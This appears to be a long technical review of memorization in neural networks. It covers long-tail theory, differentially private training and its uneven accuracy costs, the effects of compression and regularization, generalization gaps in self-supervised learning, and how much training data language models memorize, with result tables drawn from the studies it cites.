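When they train the final network, they add the logarithm of each class's held-out probability to the network's output for that class before computing the loss. Suppose the held-out prediction for a cow on sand is 10% cow and 90% camel. The camel output then starts with an advantage of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The network can't overcome this advantage using the background alone, so it has to learn to recognize the animal. For a cow on grass, the correct class already has the advantage, so the network has little left to learn from that example.

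Bayat and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known spurious features. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The table gives each method's average test accuracy and its lowest accuracy on any group, such as water birds on land. The training data had no group labels, but they chose the final version of the network using a separate validation set that had them.

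| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, new method | Average, standard training | Average, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by between 4.5 and 43.3 percentage points, but average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets. The method is useful to someone who cares about the rare groups or expects the mix of groups to change. The results don't show that less memorization improves accuracy on test data distributed like the training data.

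On Waterbirds, standard training gave higher estimated memorization scores to birds on unusual backgrounds. With memorization-aware training, the scores were lower overall and similar for all groups. This is consistent with reduced memorization causing the improvement, but doesn't prove it, because the method also gives rare examples more weight. Other methods that emphasize hard examples also help the worst group, and two of them did slightly better than memorization-aware training on Waterbirds.

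### Combining things seen only once

In the basic long-tail model, memorizing an example helps only with others from the same group. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could also use memorized parts in new combinations. They trained networks to predict the sum of the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits from MNIST, but the researchers also included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. They gave each character a value from 0 to 9 and used it exactly once in the training set.

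A network can infer the value of such a character if it has already learned the digits. If a 3, a 5 and an unknown character add up to 15, the character must be worth 7. At test time, Zhou and colleagues put two of the characters in the same triple, which never happened during training. They compared networks trained without weight decay, which fitted the training data almost perfectly, with networks trained with strong weight decay, which fitted it less closely.

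| How the network combines the three images | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately and adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then two layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

In the first three designs, strong weight decay kept the network from fully fitting a few rare examples. The training loss stayed below 0.06, but the test loss rose by a factor of about 5 to 16. The fourth design also fitted its training data but failed on the new combinations. Memorizing the characters helped only when the network had a separate, reusable result for each image.

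The test used the same ten character images as the training set, so it shows that networks can reuse memorized images but not that they can recognize new drawings of the same characters. Strong weight decay may also have made the networks worse at ordinary digits. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can also lower accuracy on combinations, for example if a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to appear with a misleading one.

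### Does memorization increase with model size?

Larger networks have more capacity to memorize, but they don't necessarily memorize more labels. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) measured how wide a convolutional network must be to fit subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. With fixed training settings and random labels, the network had to be about 2.5 times as wide to fit ten times as many images. With the true labels, it had to be 1.6 to 2.5 times as wide, since a network can predict many of those labels from other images. When the images were replaced with random pixels, it had to be 3.2 to 5 times as wide.

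They also trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but made confident, conflicting predictions on the test images. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on both. If memorized labels spread consistently to similar images, the networks trained on the same random labels should have agreed more often on the test images. The long-tail theory requires some spreading within a subpopulation. The result suggests that this spreading doesn't extend far, although few CIFAR-10 test images have a very close match in the training set.

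In Lukasik and colleagues' experiments with true labels, the deeper networks had a lower average memorization score but memorized more labels almost completely.

Lukasik and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a small network is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Distillation improved test accuracy and reduced memorization, mostly of examples whose memorization scores rise with network size. But the larger network's outputs contain more information than the labels, such as how much a heron looks like an aeroplane. This information may have made the small network more accurate, with less memorization as a consequence.

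Researchers usually measure memorization in language models by testing whether a model can reproduce or predict particular passages, and this kind of memorization does increase with model size. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that it is stronger and lasts longer in the larger models of the Pythia family. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that larger models also memorize faster, even when the sequences have no pattern to learn.

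Larger models memorize most of the sequences that smaller ones do, and others as well. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that a model with 0.5 billion had memorized, along with many others. An engineer can therefore train a small model first to find many of the passages that a larger one is likely to memorize, but will miss those that only the larger model memorizes.

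## What does accuracy lose when memorization is limited?

Engineers limit memorization deliberately when they train with differential privacy, and often as a side effect when they shrink or regularize a network. Networks trained with differential privacy are less accurate than ordinary ones, and rare groups usually lose the most accuracy. But much of the loss in early experiments came from poor training methods rather than the limit on memorization.

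### How differential privacy caps the memorization score

Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by limiting how much any one example can change the result of training. Let S and S′ be two training sets that differ in one example, and let E be any set of networks that training could produce. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) is in E] + δ

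for every such S, S′ and E. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. δ allows for rare failures and is usually below 1/n, so the examples here ignore it.

To apply this to memorization, let E be the networks that label example i correctly. Write q for the probability of getting such a network when example i is in the training set, and p for the probability when it is left out. The guarantee gives q ≤ e^ε p + δ, so

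memorization score = q − p ≤ (e^ε − 1)p + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

The last expression is the cap that Feldman uses. For ε = 0.1, it is about 0.105, so every label's score stays well below 0.5, which Feldman suggests as a threshold for calling a label memorized.

Above ε = 0.69, this cap is greater than 1 and no longer limits anything. We can get a tighter one by also applying the guarantee to the networks that get example i wrong. The two inequalities together give

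memorization score ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

The last column of the table is for a label that a network would guess correctly only 10% of the time without training on it.

| ε | Highest possible score | Highest chance of fitting a label that is otherwise a one-in-ten guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 27% |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 96% |
| 8 | 0.999 | over 99.9% |

The average score equals the expected generalization gap, so a private algorithm can have a gap of 20 points only if ε is at least ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

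Strict privacy also limits learning from small groups of examples. Changing k examples instead of one multiplies ε by k. With ε = 0.1 and five similar training photographs of herons from below, a network that would otherwise guess their labels correctly 10% of the time can be right at most 0.1 × e^0.5, or 16%, of the time. The guarantee permits perfect accuracy on such photographs only if there are more than 20 of them.

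At ε = 8, a common setting in experiments, differential privacy allows a network to memorize almost any label, so its limit on memorization can't explain any accuracy that private training loses at that setting.

### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of B training examples and compute the gradient of the loss for each one separately.
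2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by B. Use the result to update the parameters.
4. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Clipping limits how far one example can move the parameters, and the noise hides the movement that remains. More noise makes each step more private but less useful. The length of the noise vector also grows with the number of parameters, so many researchers expected large networks to do badly under private training.

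### How much of the loss came from poor methods?

Feldman cites results that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2017. They trained many networks on separate parts of the data and used the networks' noisy votes to label examples for another network, rather than using DP-SGD. That network classified 82.7% of test images correctly on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same model without privacy. On MNIST, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. Feldman expected better techniques to recover some of the lost accuracy, but argued that some loss was unavoidable because the data have a long tail.

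De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) showed in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* how much the training method affects accuracy. They trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD and improved the method in steps, keeping ε at 8.

| Training method | Validation accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| + group normalization | 66.3 | 67.9 |
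| + batches of 4,096 images instead of 256 | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| + weight standardization | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| + 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4 | 79.4 |
| + averaging the parameters over training | 79.7 | 81.5 |

Group normalization replaces batch normalization, which DP-SGD can't use because it mixes information from different images. Using altered copies of each image doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the method averages the copies' gradients before clipping.

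Without privacy, the same kind of network classifies more than 95% of test images correctly, so better methods recovered about 29 of the 44 points that the baseline had lost. But the baseline was weaker than the best earlier work, which reached 71.7% with a similar privacy guarantee. De and colleagues reached 81.4% with larger batches and more copies, recovering about 10 of the 23 points between that earlier record and the accuracy without privacy.

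A lack of memorization probably explains little of the remaining loss of about 14 points. An ordinary network would correctly label about 95% of the training images if each were left out of training in turn, so it needs to memorize only about 5% of the labels. The private network fitted only 81.5% of its training labels, so most of its errors were on labels that an ordinary network could have predicted from the other images. Its generalization gap was under two points because it learned too little from the data as a whole.

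Pretraining on public images recovers most of the remaining lost accuracy. De and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without privacy, then on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. It reached 96.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. At ε = 1 it reached 94.7%, compared with about 56% without pretraining. On ImageNet, private training from scratch reached 32.4% at ε = 8. A larger network, pretrained on four billion other images, reached 86.7% at ε = 8 and 83.8% at ε = 0.5, compared with 88.5% without privacy.

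At ε = 0.5, no label can have a memorization score above 0.25, yet the network lost less than five points of accuracy. The public images may supply what the network would otherwise have to memorize, so this result doesn't show that a network trained from scratch could do without memorization. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover those images, and De and colleagues didn't account for the privacy lost by trying different training settings.

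### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Progress without public data has been slower since then. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses De and colleagues' 56.4% as its DP-SGD result for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Its own method reaches 82.96% but protects only the images, not their labels, which is a weaker guarantee. The new training algorithm in *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) does slightly better than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 when ε is above 1. The new method in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reaches 72.82% on CIFAR-10 at best, compared with 68.45% for its DP-SGD baseline.

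Methods that build on pretrained networks are more accurate. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reports the highest accuracy yet for private training on CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. Its method trains a small network on privately generated artificial embeddings (numerical summaries of images).

Results on CIFAR-10 may not predict how well private training works on the data that most need privacy. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) tested private training on medical images. One of the datasets, EyePACS, contains photographs of retinas graded for diabetic eye disease. The table gives the area under the curve, a measure on which guessing scores 50%.

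| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image filters plus a small network, no public data | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Wide ResNet pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

The first network loses less accuracy to privacy, but mainly because it is inaccurate even without privacy, where the best published result is 95.1%. The pretrained network loses only 2.8 points at ε = 8 but 14.3 at ε = 1. The cap on memorization is much tighter at ε = 1, but DP-SGD also adds more noise there, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that the techniques that helped greatly on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results on medical images. For example, using several altered copies of each image generally lowered the scores on EyePACS.

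### Why small groups lose most in theory

Feldman illustrates the unequal loss of accuracy with a classification problem that has ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. A learner that has seen no examples from a subpopulation can only guess its label, and is right 10% of the time. If a learner's memorization scores can't exceed 0.5, it labels a subpopulation with one training example correctly at most 60% of the time, while the best learner always does. A differentially private learner with ε = ln 6, or about 1.8, has the same limit.

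The loss in accuracy is therefore 40% of the share of new examples that match a singleton. That share is about 3.7% with 50,000 training examples and about 8.8% with 10,000, because more subpopulations appear only once in the smaller training set.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error with scores capped at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
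| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose one dataset of 60,000 examples combines the groups in the first two rows. The same cap on memorization lowers accuracy by more than twice as many points for the smaller group as for the larger one. A group of equal size but greater variety, as in the third row, also loses about twice as much. However, the first row has the largest increase in error relative to what was achievable, with the error nearly doubling.

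These figures use the theorem that Assylbekov and Takhanov corrected. They still hold as averages here if the learner misses every singleton at the same rate.

Feldman suggests setting a different level of privacy or regularization for each group to even out the loss of accuracy. A looser privacy guarantee for a minority group would improve the network's accuracy on that group but expose its members' data more.

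### Measured disparities under private training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured unequal losses of accuracy in several tasks. In the most detailed experiment, they cut the "8"s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. An ordinary network got 97% of test "8"s and 99% of test "2"s right. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 got 77% of the "8"s and 98% of the "2"s right.

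Rare examples tend to have large gradients because the network fits them badly. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the "8"s and less than 3 for the common digits. A clipping limit of 1 shrinks both to the same length, so the "8"s lose most of their extra effect on the parameters. A random batch of 256 images has only two or three "8"s, so the noise can easily exceed what remains of that effect. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on "8"s only to 93%, so most of the drop required both.

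The other experiments gave similar results:

- **Faces.** The training set had 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones. Private training reduced the accuracy of gender classification more for the darker-skinned faces.
- **Tweets.** Sentiment classification lost more accuracy on African-American English than on Standard American English. The task was artificial, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had added an emoji that revealed the class and group to 90% of the tweets.
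- **Animals and plants.** On photographs from iNaturalist, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on several small ones. It still did well on reptiles, another small class, so size isn't the only factor.

The MNIST result is weak evidence for the long-tail theory, although Feldman cites this work in support of it. The "8"s had 500 training examples, and a network could have memorized nearly all of them without violating the privacy guarantee at ε = 6.23. The network failed because of how DP-SGD handles large gradients. Better methods might reduce the disparity, but De and colleagues report accuracies averaged over whole test sets, which don't show whether accuracy on rare groups caught up.

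An experiment by Nicholas Carlini, Úlfar Erlingsson and Papernot, which Feldman also cites, is closer to the theory. For each image, they found the strictest privacy level at which a network still classified it correctly. The images classified correctly only at the loosest privacy levels were outliers or atypical examples of their class.

Later researchers have mostly treated the disparity as established. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), for example, looks for ways to prevent it. Li and colleagues argue that privacy methods are unfair to unusual people because these methods suppress valid but atypical examples along with noisy ones.

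### Compressing a network

Compressing a trained network may leave it less able to store exceptions. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each level of pruning. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and the test images for which the networks' most common answer changed.

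| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected unequally (of 1,000) | Images with a changed answer (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

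Pruning 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by about four points, but the effect was uneven across most classes. The classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so the results for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are close to what chance alone would produce.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven harm than pruning. This is true for a given saving in memory, since 8-bit weights take about a quarter of the usual space and affect far fewer classes than 70% pruning. But pruning 30% of the weights gave the same accuracy as 8-bit weights and affected fewer classes, so the conclusion doesn't hold for a given loss of accuracy.

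The images with changed answers were hard even for the uncompressed networks, which got about 40% of them right. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these images, compared with 9% of the others. They also said 44% of these images required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

This fits the idea that compression removes what a network has learned about unusual images. But networks change their answers most easily on borderline images, and even switching to 16-bit weights, which barely affected accuracy, changed about 2,000 answers. Hooker and colleagues also studied test images and didn't measure how many training labels the pruned networks had memorized, so their results support the long-tail theory only indirectly.

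### Does ordinary regularization show that memorization is unnecessary?

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with random ones. They tried six kinds of regularization, including dropout, weight decay and noise added to the images, each at many strengths. Several, especially dropout, greatly reduced how many random labels the networks fitted, but hardly changed the accuracy on new images of networks trained on the true labels.

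Arpit and colleagues concluded that regularization can hinder memorization without hurting what networks learn from real data, and that networks don't fit real data by brute-force memorization. Feldman reads them as saying that learning doesn't require memorization, and replies that the regularized networks still memorized. With the true labels, nearly all of them reached almost perfect training accuracy but at most 78% test accuracy. This gap of about 22 points means their average memorization score was about 0.22.

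Feldman's reply is a convincing criticism of the experiment. To fit random labels, a network has to memorize about 90% of them, but to fit the true labels it had to memorize only about a fifth. A regularizer can therefore prevent a network from fitting random labels and still leave it enough capacity to fit the true ones. But the reply doesn't show that the networks needed to memorize that fifth to be accurate.

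As evidence that limiting memorization lowers accuracy, Feldman points to the only two regularizers that reduced training accuracy on the true labels, to around 97%. One hid random parts of the image and the other added noise to it. With these two, the networks that fitted fewer random labels also did worse on new images, as the long-tail theory predicts. But both methods also destroy information in the image, which could lower accuracy even if memorization were useless.

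Another result from Arpit and colleagues fits Feldman's view more easily. When they replaced some MNIST training images with pure noise, the network needed more capacity to reach its best accuracy on real digits. They suggest that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real images. Limiting capacity can therefore reduce accuracy when a network is going to fit its outliers anyway.

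A better test would use a regularizer that leaves the images intact but stops networks from fitting some of the true labels. Becker and colleagues' random-label penalty did this on ImageNet, and test accuracy rose, though their network was far from the best available.

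## Do more data or pretrained features remove the need to memorize?

More data and pretrained features can reduce how many labels a network memorizes, and some accurate classifiers have generalization gaps of only a few percentage points. But a small gap limits only how much the network memorizes labels on average. A system with a small gap can still memorize particular passages or images, and when it has only a few examples of some group, it may have to store a lot of irrelevant detail about those examples.

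### Accurate classifiers with small gaps

Self-supervised learning trains a network, called an encoder, on images without their labels. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar representations (lists of numbers) and copies of other images different ones. Engineers then freeze the encoder and fit a simple classifier, usually a single linear layer, to the representations and the images' labels.

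Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, measured the generalization gaps of many systems that train a simple classifier on self-supervised features. On CIFAR-10, a SimCLR encoder with a linear layer classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly, a gap of 1.97 points. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained end to end on the labels classified 100% and 86% correctly. The linear layer also had little ability to memorize. When all the labels were random, it fitted only 22% of them, while Inception fitted them all.

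Comparing a gap of 2 points with one of 14 exaggerates the benefit of self-supervision, because SimCLR's pretraining depends on augmentation, which neither system used when fitting the labels. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020), an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with standard augmentation reached 95.0% test accuracy, so its gap was at most 5 points. The SimCLR system probably memorized fewer labels than that network, but it was 3 points less accurate.

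### Splitting the gap into three parts

Bansal and colleagues explain the small gaps with an experiment on wrong labels. They replace 5% of the training labels with random ones, refit the classifier, and score its answers against the original labels. The table gives the results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, where a random label is right a tenth of the time, so 4.5% of the training labels are wrong. The last column is calculated for a network with 86% test accuracy that fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

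| Images scored | Labels used in training | SimCLR | Network that fits every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | Original | 93.97% | 100% |
| All training images | 5% random | 93.75% | 95.5% |
| Mislabelled training images only | 5% random | 92.97% | 0% |
| Test images | Original | 92.00% | 86% |

Each step down the table corresponds to one part of the gap:

- The robustness gap is the drop from the first row to the second. It measures how much the wrong labels lower accuracy on the training set as a whole, which is 0.22 points for SimCLR.
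- The memorization gap is the drop from the second row to the third. It is large if the classifier repeats the wrong labels it trained on. For SimCLR it is 0.78 points.
- The rationality gap is the drop from the third row to the fourth, or 0.97 points. A positive value means that the classifier does better on an image with a wrong label than on one with no label at all, which is why the name suggests irrational behavior.

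The three drops add up to the generalization gap. If a drop is negative, it counts as zero, so the gap is at most the sum of the three parts.

SimCLR's linear layer correctly classifies 93% of the training images that had wrong labels, while the network that fits every label correctly classifies none of them. That network's robustness, memorization and rationality gaps are 4.5, 95.5 and 0 points. Their sum of 100 points is a useless upper bound on its actual generalization gap of 14 points, so the decomposition is informative only for classifiers that leave most wrong labels unfitted.

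The next table gives the parts for several self-supervised systems, in percentage points except test accuracy. AMDIM is another method that compares altered copies of images, and BigBiGAN learns its features by generating images.

| Dataset and method | Test accuracy | Gap | Robustness | Memorization | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 92.00% | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
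| CIFAR-10, AMDIM | 87.38% | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, SimCLRv2 | 77.25% | 10.92 | 0.75 | 7.45 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet, BigBiGAN | 50.24% | 29.60 | 3.13 | 25.19 | 1.27 |

The memorization gap is the largest part of the generalization gap for most systems, especially those with wide generalization gaps. Self-supervision doesn't guarantee a small generalization gap. On ImageNet, most of the systems had gaps of 8 to 15 points, not far below the 16 points of the ResNet-50 with standard training in the first section. A linear layer for 1,000 classes has a hundred times as many parameters as one for ten classes, which gives it more capacity to fit individual labels.

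When Bansal and colleagues added ten altered copies of each training image, SimCLRv2's gap fell from 10.92 points to 1.00, while test accuracy rose only from 77.25% to 77.65%. Part of this fall is probably due to how the gap was measured, because training accuracy seems to include the altered copies, which are harder to classify than the original images. Some of the other systems had negative gaps with augmentation.

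### Does a simple last layer guarantee little memorization?

Bansal and colleagues also prove a limit on the memorization gap:

memorization gap ≤ (1/η) × √(C / 2n),

where η is the share of labels replaced at random, n is the number of training examples, and C measures the complexity of the last layer. C is at most the number of bits needed to write that layer down. The size of the encoder doesn't appear in the formula, because the encoder never uses the labels and so can't adapt to the wrong ones.

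The description length C alone gives a very weak guarantee. With 50,000 images and 5% noise, C would have to be less than one bit to limit the memorization gap to 5 points, and no more than a few hundred bits to keep it below 100 points. By comparison, a linear layer on ResNet-50 features has about 20,000 weights for ten classes.

The experiments therefore use a finer version of C, which measures how closely the classifier's mistakes follow the random labels. Bansal and colleagues estimate it by repeating the noisy training 20 times. The resulting upper bound on the generalization gap is 15.75 points for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and about 47 or 48 points for two systems on ImageNet. These bounds are much better than the vacuous ones of classical theory. But computing them requires measuring something very close to the memorization gap itself, and they also include the measured robustness and rationality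 gaps.

### Did the memorization move into pretraining?

Frozen layers can hide memorization. This happened when Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of a network whose earlier layers had already learned from all the labels.

SimCLR's small gap on CIFAR-10 has a different explanation, which is that the system memorizes few labels. Its encoder is trained without labels, and neither stage of training uses the test images. The gap equals the average memorization score, so leaving a training image out of both stages would lower the chance of classifying it correctly by only about 0.02 on average.

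The encoder may still memorize images. Methods like SimCLR reward it for telling each training image apart from all the others, and an older method, Instance Discrimination, treats every image as its own class. Bansal and colleagues describe an extreme encoder that outputs useful features for its training images and zeros for any other image. A linear layer trained on those features would still have high training accuracy and ignore wrong labels, but it could only guess on new images. The robustness and memorization gaps would stay small, and the entire drop in accuracy would appear in the rationality gap.

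The measured rationality gaps are far smaller than in this example, but some are positive. Pretraining included the mislabelled training images but not the test images, so SimCLR's gap of 0.97 points may come from slightly better features for the images used in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues prove that adding each test image to the training set with a random label, and then retraining everything, would raise test accuracy by about the size of the rationality gap. For SimCLR, this would require a full training run for each test image and raise accuracy by about one point.

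*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) uses a leave-one-out score, which needs no labels, to measure how much an encoder memorizes an image. The score compares the alignment loss on that image for encoders trained with it and encoders trained without it. This loss is small when an encoder gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image. An ordinary sparrow photo should score low, because the encoder learns to align its copies from similar photos. For a photo unlike the others in the training set, nothing in the training objective makes an encoder trained without it align the copies, so the score can be higher.

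The paper concludes that this memorization improves accuracy on later tasks. This resembles Feldman's argument, except that the encoder memorizes rare images instead of rare labels. Pretraining can therefore reduce label memorization without ending memorization. The same caution applies to private training that follows public pretraining.

### Training on each example only once

With enough data, a network can train on each example only once, so its accuracy on examples just before it trains on them estimates its accuracy on new data. After training, the gap between training and test accuracy also tends to be small, because a single update changes a large network's predictions only slightly.

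Nakkiran and colleagues compared this with ordinary training. They trained the same kind of network twice, for the same number of steps. One copy went through 50,000 images 100 times, and the other went through 5 million images once. They stopped both copies when the first finished its 100 passes, or earlier if its training error fell to 1%. They compared the copies by their soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

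The two copies had similar soft errors on test images, even though one had seen 100 times as many different images and the other had a wide generalization gap. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the difference was often under 3 points. Nakkiran and colleagues got a similar result in a smaller test with real photographs of hunting dogs and birds, which compared 120 passes over 10,000 images with fewer than eight passes over 155,000.

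These results suggest that extra data helps mainly by letting training continue longer. A network that repeats its data improves about as fast as one with fresh data until it has fitted nearly all its labels, and then it stops improving. With a larger training set, it reaches that point later and with a lower test error.

The network that repeated its data predicted about as well as the other, but it must have memorized many more labels, because its gap was much wider. This shows that a network can reach that accuracy with little memorization if it has 5 million images, but not that it could do so with only 50,000. A group with one photograph among 50,000 would have about 100 among 5 million, and the network could predict most of their labels from the other photographs in the group. This fits the hypothesis of Becker and colleagues that image-specific features are useful mainly when data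 are scarce. The larger dataset would also have new singletons, from groups about 100 times rarer, but these would make up a smaller share of the data if the tail gets thin enough.

The 5 million images are a poor test of the long tail, though. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so Nakkiran and colleagues used synthetic images generated by a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's training set and labelled by another network. The diffusion model is unlikely to produce many kinds of bird that its training images lacked. The synthetic images also seem to be worse training data than real ones. On synthetic test images, a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 real images had an error of 9.6%, and one trained on 50,000 synthetic images had an error of 10.6%. Five million new photographs might therefore have given the single-pass network a bigger advantage.

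Nakkiran and colleagues report other limits. The two copies differed more when the training set was small or when they were trained without data augmentation. In a linear regression with 20 examples and 1,000 variables, fresh data gave much better predictions than reusing the same examples. The comparison also ends when the first copy stops learning, though the single-pass copy would keep improving with more new images.

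### Language models with small gaps and memorized passages

Large language models learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, from huge collections of text. Nakkiran and colleagues give GPT-3 and T5 as examples of models that are too small to fit all their training data. Such a model has a small average gap, but it can still memorize particular passages.

Feldman and colleagues cite an attack by Milad Nasr and others on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that ChatGPT used in 2023. The attackers estimated from the text they extracted that at least 0.852% of the model's training data could be recovered. The extracted text included personal addresses and web links that seem of little use for predicting other text.

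Memorizing this much text has little effect on the gap. Suppose a model predicts every word correctly in 0.852% of its training text, and half the words correctly in the rest and in new text. Its gap is 0.00852 × 50, or about 0.43 percentage points. With a training set of a trillion words, the model would still have memorized about 8.5 billion of them. A gap this small therefore does not rule out that the model has memorized someone's address.

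Extraction doesn't measure quite the same thing as the memorization score. Usynin and colleagues explain that the score extends to models trained without labels if we replace accuracy on the label with another measure of performance on the example. For text, this could be the share of a passage's words that the model predicts correctly. The result is often called counterfactual memorization because it compares the model with one that never saw the passage.

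Suppose an address appears once in the training data. Models trained with it predict 90% of its words, and models trained without it predict 20%, so its score is the difference, 0.7. A software licence that appears on thousands of websites would score close to 0, because removing one copy leaves all the others. But the model may still be able to reproduce the whole licence, which would then count as memorized under an extraction attack. The same attack could miss the address if the attacker didn't find the right prompt.

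Usynin and colleagues report that some researchers think the score is better at finding memorized rare examples because it ignores duplicated text. For copyright, though, the licence matters just as much. Training for a single pass doesn't prevent memorization either, because a model that goes through a web collection once may still see thousands of copies of a popular passage.

### How much information must a model store?

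A network may need to store very little to memorize a label, because a label from ten classes takes just over three bits. Passages extracted from trained models raise the separate question of how much of the training examples themselves an accurate model has to store.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) measures memorization with conditional mutual information. This is the number of bits by which seeing the trained model reduces an observer's uncertainty about the training examples, when the observer already knows the exact distribution of the data. Because the observer knows the distribution, the measure includes only information specific to the training set.

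In one of their problems, each example is a list of d bits and belongs to one of many groups. Each group has a small set of bits that are the same in all its examples, and the other bits are random. The learner has to name the group of a new example.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups, each example has d = 10,000 bits, and each group fixes 500 of them. The learner has one example from each group, so it can't determine which bits are fixed. It can store all the examples and choose the one that agrees with the new example on the most bits. The example from the correct group agrees on about 5,250 bits, and each of the others on about 5,000, give or take 50. If the learner stores only 2,500 bits of each example, the correct one agrees on about 1,312 and the others on about 1,250, give or take 25. On average, about six of the 999 wrong examples would reach 1,312 by chance.

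A learner that knew each group's fixed bits could use a much smaller model. Checking 20 of a group's fixed bits is enough to tell it from the other 999 groups almost every time, and storing their positions and values takes about 300 bits. A learner that doesn't know the fixed bits stores thousands of irrelevant bits because it can't pick out the relevant ones.

Brown and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. In their version, the number of fixed bits is close to the smallest that makes the problem solvable. Any learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all n × d bits in its training set. They prove a stronger result for a simplified form of text prediction. Each source of text has its own hidden string of bits, and a training example is a noisy copy of the start of that string. The learner has to predict the next bit of a new, equally noisy copy,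 which may end at any point. A learner that has seen only one example from a source must store nearly all of that example, including the noise.

They also trained simple neural networks and other classifiers on artificial data from the group-naming problem, then tried to recover the singletons by querying the classifiers. On average, they recovered more than 97% of the bits. The theorems alone don't show that such an attack would be practical.

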